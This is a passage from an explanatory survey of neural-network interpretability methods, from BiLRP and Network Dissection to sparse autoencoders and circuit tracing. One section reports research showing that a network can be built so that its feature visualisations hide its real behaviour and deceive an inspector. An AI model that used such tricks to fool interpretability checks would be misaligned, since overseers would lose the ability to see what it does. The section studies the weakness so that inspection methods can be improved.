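The smallest case has one hidden neuron that adds two cells, h = x₁ + x₂. If one drawing lights only the first cell and another lights only the second, the dot product of the drawings is 0. Both drawings have a representation of 1, so the dot product of their representations is 1. This similarity comes entirely from pairing the first cell of one drawing with the second cell of the other. Separate heat maps of the two drawings would show that both cells matter, but in larger images they wouldn't show which part of one drawing matched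 which part of the other.

For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which is based on layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides each number in a representation among the pixels of its own image. If Rᵢₘ is the share of pixel i in number m, and R′ⱼₘ is the share of pixel j in the same number for the other image, then the pair receives

Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ R′ⱼₘ

BiLRP was tested on a network that had learned to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are known. Its results were closer to the correct pairs than those of three simpler methods. However, BiLRP has a setting that works best within a certain range, and ordinary photographs have no known correct answer to help choose it.

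In the image network VGG-16, some matches were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds or the front parts of two aeroplanes, but others were not. In one pair of photographs with a large animal in each, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the side of the first. The network also seemed good at recognising a scene while people moved around in it. But in a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, much of the similarity between frames came from the corner flag, and in a video of a golfer, much of it came from a small red object in the grass.

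Eberle and colleagues then compared scanned astronomical tables from 15th- to 17th-century books. VGG-16 didn't distinguish between digits, and part of its similarity score came from the tables' borders. A network built to detect pairs of neighbouring digits matched the correct numbers, even when they were in different places. This difference was clear from a single pair of tables, but the overall similarity scores would have hidden it.

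### What an example leaves open

Even a well-chosen example leaves a person guessing how it matches the input. In the horse photographs, the match could be the horse or the copyright tag.

In an extreme case, Koh and Liang attacked 591 test photographs separately, each time altering one of 1,800 training photographs so slightly that it would be identical to the original in an ordinary 8-bit image file. After they retrained the last layer of Inception, its answer reversed for 335 of the test photographs. An influence method could identify the altered training photograph, but showing it to a person wouldn't explain the reversal, because the person couldn't see the alteration.

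BiLRP shows where two images match. If it connects the tags in two photographs of horses, a user knows that the match is in the tags, but not whether the network responds to the letters, their colour or just a bright mark in a corner. To separate such properties, Meike Nauta and colleagues in 2020 changed one property of a photograph at a time, such as its hue, texture or shape, and measured how far the similarity to a ProtoPNet prototype fell. This can reveal that a match depends on colour even though the patches also share a shape, but it only tests properties that somebody has thought to change.

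## Reading single neurons and testing for human concepts, 2014 to 2021

A heat map shows which parts of an input mattered, and a similar example shows what the input resembles, but neither identifies the property that the network responded to. Other researchers looked for that property by working out what individual neurons detect. In a convolutional network, they usually count all copies of one template as a single neuron, which has an activation at every position in the image.

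### Top images and feature visualisation

The simplest way to study a single neuron is to run the network on a large collection of images and look at the few that activate the neuron most. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognise places. People who viewed the images judged that many neurons detected objects, such as table lamps, although the training labels named only places.

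Top images usually have several things in common. If a neuron's nine strongest images all show aeroplanes against a blue sky, it may respond to the aeroplanes or to the sky. Feature visualisation tries to separate the two by constructing an image. A program starts from random noise and uses a backward pass to calculate how the neuron's activation a would change with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

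x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Simonyan and colleagues made such images for whole classes in 2013, and Chris Olah and colleagues refined the method in 2017. Without restrictions, the method tends to produce noisy patterns like those in adversarial examples. Researchers therefore add conditions, such as requiring the image to still activate the neuron after a slight shift or rotation, so the final image reflects these conditions as well as the neuron.

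If each cell in the 3 by 3 grid can range from 0 to 1, the method lights every cell to which a perceptron gives a positive weight and darkens every cell with a negative one. For the perceptron with two corrections, this lights the four corners and leaves the centre cell at its starting value, because its weight is zero. The picture is a good guide to that perceptron. For the perceptron with eight corrections, the method lights the top row, the bottom row and the right-hand cell between them. This reversed C scores 7, while an X scores only 2. The image that activates a neuron most may therefore look very different from the images it has to recognise.

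### Network Dissection

Looking at pictures one neuron at a time is slow, and people may disagree about what they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a program can compare them with a neuron's activations:

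1. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions.
2. In each image, mark the region M where the neuron exceeds it.
3. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L by dividing the area that lies in both by the area that lies in at least one. Add up the areas over all the images before dividing.
4. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest result, and count it as a detector if the result is above 0.04.

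If a neuron marks 600 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels and 400 pixels belong to both regions, the score is 400/1,200, or 0.33. The required score is only 0.04, which two regions of equal size reach when they share about 8 percent of their area. One reason to set the threshold so low is that the marked regions are small. If sky covers 10 percent of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5 percent of all pixels, all of them sky, scores only 0.5/10 = 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

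They also asked people to check the labels for an AlexNet trained on places. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 91 percent of the human labels and 71 percent of the automatic ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns. The method is limited to labels in this collection, and it labelled one neuron "chequered" that people had described as a window detector.

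Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013, in the paper that described adversarial examples, that both were equally easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures by rotating the representation. With two neurons, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same answers. But the mixtures matched 80 percent fewer different concepts than the original neurons did. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual neurons, even though the network could have worked equally well without this.

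### Removing neurons

A neuron can match a concept without affecting the network's answers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing neurons selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other neurons. This finding led some researchers to doubt that readable neurons matter.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how much removing neurons reduced a network's accuracy on each class. The network, VGG-16, was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron detected aeroplanes, although no training label mentioned them. A threshold on this neuron's activation separated ImageNet's aeroplane photographs from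 its other photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

For each scene class, the researchers removed one neuron at a time by setting its output to zero, and ranked the neurons by how much accuracy for that class fell. The four that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

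| Neurons removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (guessing gives 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 neurons, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, but it recognised other scenes almost as well as before, so an average over all classes hides their effect. The same pattern held across the other classes. This is good evidence that the network uses these neurons, but it doesn't test whether their labels are correct. A neuron that responds to any large white area would also match the label "snow", and removing it would make ski resorts harder to recognise.

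### Testing for a concept the user chooses

Some concepts have no neuron of their own, but a layer may still represent them by a combination of neurons. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to look for such combinations, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a user goes through these steps:

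1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images. Thirty images of a concept were enough in some of the experiments.
2. Record a layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v. They give the direction in which activations change when stripes are present.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h contains the rates at which the zebra score changes with each activation in the layer. If S is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score.
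4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S.
5. Repeat everything with other random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.8, 0.6). If three zebra photographs have the gradients (2, −1), (1, 1) and (0.5, −1), the values of S are 1.0, 1.4 and −0.2. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Because only the sign of S counts, a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount would get a higher TCAV score than the concept in this example.

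Tests on two widely used image networks gave sensible results. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Unlike a heat map, the score covers a whole class and measures the influence of a concept the user chose in advance.

Step 5 is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, yields some direction. But the step can't detect a flaw in the concept images, since those stay the same. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, and the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs of CEOs showed people in suits. Similarly, a "striped" direction learned mainly from pictures of animals might also encode fur, and the user would then get a stable, significant score for the wrong concept.

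### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term "concept bottleneck model" in 2020 for a network that has to calculate its answer from human concepts. One part of the network estimates which concepts are present in the image, and a final classifier, often linear, uses only these estimates. The model might classify a bird as a barn swallow because it detected blue wings and yellow legs. A user can see how much each concept contributed and correct a wrong estimate to find out whether the answer changes.

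Someone has to choose the concepts, and a poor choice makes the model less accurate. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The language model GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It then labels up to about 1,000 images by whether the concept is present. The researchers train a new layer to predict these labels and a linear classifier to choose the class from those predictions. They don't use the autoencoder's features directly, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature detects.

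The main weakness of concept bottlenecks is information leakage. The network's estimate for each concept is a graded number, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. If two species both have yellow legs but the network outputs 0.91 for one and 0.94 for the other, the final classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. Earlier researchers found that, with enough concepts, they got about the same accuracy when they replaced the concepts with random words.

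Using fewer concepts reduces leakage. De Santis and colleagues counted the fewest concepts needed to account for at least 95 percent of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. For contributions of 4, −3, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the total is 10 and the four largest add up to 9.6, so the count is four. They adjusted each model until the average count was five, then compared the models' accuracies.

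| | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| New method | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| Best of the other concept models tested | 69.12% | 64.55% | 62.20% |

*Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News, March 2026) describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction. Five is an average over images and classes, so a single prediction may depend on more.

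In one example, the model mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A doctor could notice such an error if the concept's name describes what the network responds to. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to check this, because the part that predicts the concepts is still an ordinary network. Leakage also remains. On the birds, real concepts beat random words when the average count was three to five, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more.

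### Circuits in InceptionV1

A person who knows what the neurons in two neighbouring layers detect can also interpret the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. They called a set of features and the weights connecting them a circuit.

Their best-supported example is a family of curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The researchers give seven arguments for this reading:

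- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate a detector strongly contain curves in its orientation.
- Drawn curves activate it too, but straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
- When someone rotates an image, the activation fades in one detector and grows in the next.
- The incoming weights look like a method for finding curves.
- Later neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect.
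- When the researchers set all the weights by hand to detect curves, the result behaved much like the original.

Some of the incoming weights come from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each connection is a block of 5 by 5 weights, one for each relative position. Between detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. These weights form a template, which people can read because they know what its inputs mean. Hinton could read his family-tree network for the same reason. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) covers these connections.

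The same approach works on some later neurons. One detects cars by combining windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows near the top of its region and for wheels near the bottom. Other neurons detect dogs' heads in two separate pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other before a later neuron combines them.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One, labelled 4e:55, responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. They concluded that this neuron mixes different features rather than detecting a subtle pattern shared by cats and cars, because feature visualisation showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

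Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to follow. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The car detector showed how such neurons might arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, perhaps because this takes fewer neurons. Olah and colleagues call this spreading superposition.

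The case for curve detectors is strong because seven kinds of evidence support it. The researchers often relied on fewer tests for more complex neurons, and they admitted that even for curves, many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. They had also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, but said their evidence that different networks learn the same features was anecdotal.

### A neuron for spiders and the word "spider"

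In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers called these multimodal neurons and compared them with cells in the human brain that respond both to pictures of a famous person and to the person's written name. These neurons respond to an even wider variety of inputs than 4e:55 does, but most people can see what the inputs have in common.

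The discovery suggested that writing an object's name on something else could fool CLIP, because the name should activate the same neuron as the object. Goh and colleagues photographed a Granny Smith apple, which CLIP classified correctly with a probability of 85.6 percent. After they stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7 percent. In another test, they covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, which activate a neuron for money, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

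The researchers used their interpretation of the neurons to predict CLIP's mistakes, so these results support it. The results don't show that a single neuron caused each mistake, because a written word changes many activations at once. A more direct test would be to ablate the neuron and show CLIP the labelled apple again.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can produce feature visualisations unrelated to its normal behaviour. They built networks that treat natural photographs and synthetic images differently. In simplified form, let s be 0 for a photograph and 1 for a synthetic image, and let the neuron output

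max(0, a − 100s) + max(0, d − 100(1 − s))

where a is the activation of the original neuron, d is the activation of a decoy, and both stay between 0 and 100. For a photograph the output is a, so the network classifies it as before. For a synthetic image the output is d, so feature visualisation draws whatever activates the decoy. Someone who wanted to hide what a network does could use this trick to deceive an inspector.

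Ordinary training is unlikely to create exactly this arrangement. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that, in an unaltered InceptionV1, feature visualisations activated most layers quite differently from natural images. A visualisation can therefore activate the right neuron through activity in earlier layers that photographs seldom produce. They also proved that feature visualisation can guarantee an understanding of a neuron only under strong assumptions about the network, such as that it is linear.

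This weakens one of the seven arguments for the curve detectors but not the other six. It is a bigger problem for neuron 4e:55, because Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to rule out a common pattern. Top images don't have this problem because they are real photographs, but they don't show which of their common properties matters.

### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

If people understand a neuron, they should be able to predict what activates it. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1. They showed participants images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 92 percent of the time after seeing natural images and 82 percent after seeing synthetic feature visualisations, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

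Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task in 2023 to compare nine image networks, with 80 neurons from each, and concluded that more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task, which is that participants can often choose correctly by working out what a neuron does not detect. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the neuron. Participants should then have been right half the time.

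| | Accuracy reported in 2023 | Accuracy with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer) | 80% | 53.6% | about 27 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher score, but part of that score came from elimination. Measured against its own baseline, the transformer did better.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two open tasks. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead. Researchers often extend work on single neurons in this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for a neuron, a direction such as a concept activation vector, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, since each gives a single number for an input.

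The study compared six transformers. Two learned from labelled classes. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to each model's answer. Participants saw a feature visualisation and nine strongly activating photographs with heat maps, and then did one of these tasks:

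- **Where:** they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. A heat map of that photograph determined the score. If the click landed at percentile p of the map and the average activation was at percentile m, the score was 50 + 50(p − m)/(100 − m) when p was at least m, and 50p/m otherwise. With m = 60, a click at the 90th percentile scored 87.5.
- **What:** they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One program measured how well the description fitted the photographs, and another how far different participants' descriptions agreed.

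The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Where | Fit of the description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled classes | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled classes | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
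| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on the first three measures than ViT-B, which is the same size. The researchers selected features by how much each one helped to identify ImageNet classes, which may have favoured ViT-B. Even so, the models ranked similarly on the two tasks, and their order on the first task stayed broadly the same when the researchers scored the clicks with another type of heat map.

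Features that responded to a small, definite part of the image were easier to understand. The rank correlation between this property and the "where" score was 0.91. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and its "where" score was well above DINOv2's. Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability doesn't depend on how well a model performs, but this is harder to establish with six models, because only a correlation stronger than about 0.8 counts as significant. All the correlations with accuracy at classifying and segmenting images were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so better performance may still come with lower readability.

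Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at predicting where those features would respond.

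## Superposition and the search for separable features, from 2022

A language model has to represent far more people, places, languages and turns of phrase than any of its layers has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores each feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons, and these directions overlap. If so, we should expect polysemantic neurons, and researchers who want readable units should look for directions instead of individual neurons.

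Overlap does little harm when two directions are nearly at right angles. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but two directions picked at random in that layer typically have a cosine of about ±0.03. The number of directions that fit with such small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out whether superposition really happens. Each network receives a list x with the strengths of n features, compresses it into a smaller number of hidden activations h, and tries to recover the original list:

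h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network recovers the feature by taking the dot product of h with that direction, so the direction also serves as a template. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

When two hidden neurons represent five equally important features that are rarely present, the features' directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, its own template scores 1. The two neighbouring templates each score cos 72°, or 0.31, although their features are absent. This false signal is called interference. The other two templates score −0.81, which max(0, s) turns into 0.

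The constant b removes the remaining interference. If b is −0.31 for every feature, the neighbours' outputs drop to 0, leaving only the first feature, with an output of 0.69. The directions in the trained networks are slightly longer, which makes up for this loss. The table shows what happens when two features are present at once.

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
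|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, which are neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, which are not | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects the absent one between them. Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way. But if each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 2 percent of inputs. If each were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81 percent of inputs, and the pentagon would be useless.

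### When a network packs its features

A feature is sparse if few inputs contain it. In another of Elhage and colleagues' examples, the five features differ in importance. When all of them are usually present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and ignores the rest. When each is absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stores four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and when each is absent from 90 percent, it stores all five.

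The trade-off is easy to calculate for two features and one hidden neuron. In a simplified version, let each feature be either 0 or 1, and let it be 1 in a share p of inputs, independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. If the network gives the neuron to the first feature, the best it can do for the second is to guess its average, p, every time. Its average loss is then

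I p(1 − p)

Alternatively, it can store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). This works perfectly unless both are present, when they cancel out and both outputs are 0. The average loss is

(1 + I)p²

The second arrangement is better if p is less than I/(1 + 2I). Two equally important features should share the neuron if each is present in less than a third of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important, it has to be present in less than about 8 percent of inputs. The best arrangement changes suddenly at this threshold. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in networks they trained.

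Superposition also depends on which features occur together. The toy networks tend to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where they can't cancel each other out. They keep features that often occur together at right angles if there is room. Superposition doesn't happen without the nonlinear step at the output, because a linear network can't remove interference and always performs best when it stores only as many features as it has hidden neurons.

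These networks show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not that it happens in large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to their toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap and some are left out, from full representation, in which the network stores all of them.

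### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is a property of a whole layer, whereas being polysemantic is a property of a single neuron. A layer in superposition must have some polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons.

Suppose two neurons store two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Bau and colleagues created this situation when they rotated the representation of an image network.

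*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model has to predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next, and each has its own clear sign in the text. If the neuron comes on only for the sign of A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it comes on for the signs of both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues had tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons are active at a time, and this example helped persuade them that such models would still have polysemantic neurons.

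So the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not by itself prove that InceptionV1 uses superposition. This mattered in a later dispute about single neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features of a trained network are in superposition, someone has to recover their directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two layers. For each feature in its dictionary, the first layer compares the activations x with a template eᵢ:

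fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The second layer adds up the directions dᵢ of the active features to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training on a large collection of activations adjusts the templates, the directions and the constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. This term multiplies each fᵢ by the length of its direction, so the program can't avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and the direction very long.

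The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. When only the first feature is present, h equals d₁. But h also equals 1.62d₂ + 1.62d₅, so the second and fifth features, which are absent, would reconstruct h just as accurately. The feature strengths add up to 1 in the correct description and 3.24 in the false one. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.32, so the correct description has the lower loss.

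The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strongly the feature is present. The loss for the correct description is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest when f is 0.95, not 1.

### Features of a one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

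One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data are in this script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. This is important evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effects in the model. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The neuron most closely correlated with it responds to a mixture of languages other than English, which fits the toy model, since a text is seldom in several of them at once. An autoencoder for a second transformer, trained from different random weights, found a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the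 first.

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature because it is easy to test. To see whether it was typical, one of them rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He looked at both weak and strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron and used it to decide which tokens that unit makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

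The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. The smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, and larger ones have many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that there is an ideal set of features that a large enough dictionary would find, and that smaller ones merge similar features. But an autoencoder might also keep dividing features as its dictionary grows, and researchers have no correct list of features to check the results against.

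### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it to train three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic.

| Features in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
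| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features responded to flaws in code or to deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

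The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. The model may use some of the variation that the dictionary did not capture.

### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the image network whose curve detectors Olah and colleagues had studied neuron by neuron. Some curve orientations have no neuron that responds to them. Gorton trained autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features on drawn curves of many orientations. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to the missing orientations. The network evidently represented these curves across several neurons.

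Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones strengthened. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a mistake by the autoencoder, which is plausible because the single curves match a known family of detectors. Without such a family, a researcher would have had no obvious way to decide how strong the penalty should be. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey.

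### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to follow the steps using a replacement model.

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and hidden layers of neurons, which process each token separately. The replacement model keeps the attention but replaces the neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the hidden layers would output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The transcoder's loss again combines an error term with a penalty on active features.

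The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, using tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement's first choice matched the original's in 50 percent of cases.

To study one prompt (the text a user gives the model), they therefore add error terms to the copy that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and hold the attention weights at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model for this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

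With the attention fixed, each feature's score before its threshold is a sum. An earlier feature with activation a and connection weight w contributes a × w. If a feature for Texas has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 3 to that feature's score. The attribution graph shows the tokens, features and error terms as points and these contributions as connections between them. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the less important parts. The reduced graph typically keeps a tenth of the points and accounts for about 80 percent of the behaviour. A person then groups features with similar meanings.

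### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities or worked out the state first.

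The attribution graph shows both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital. These two paths meet in features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation, which is a stronger change than ablation.

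| Features suppressed | Also weakened | Largely unchanged | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "say a capital" | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas | Not given here |
| "say a capital" | Not given here | Not given here | Words that are not capitals |

The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This would be unexpected if the model only linked the names of two cities, so it is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. Swaps with places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention.

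The changes in the answers are stronger evidence for the graph than the changes in other features. The researchers' procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so some effects on features in those layers match the graph automatically. The graph can also show an indirect path that doesn't exist in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does, and the published cases are the successes. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found features for a possible rhyme word that were active before the model began the line. They didn't find such features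 in the rest, which could mean that the model didn't plan ahead or that the transcoder missed them.

Other researchers can check such results on models with public weights, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Readable features in random networks

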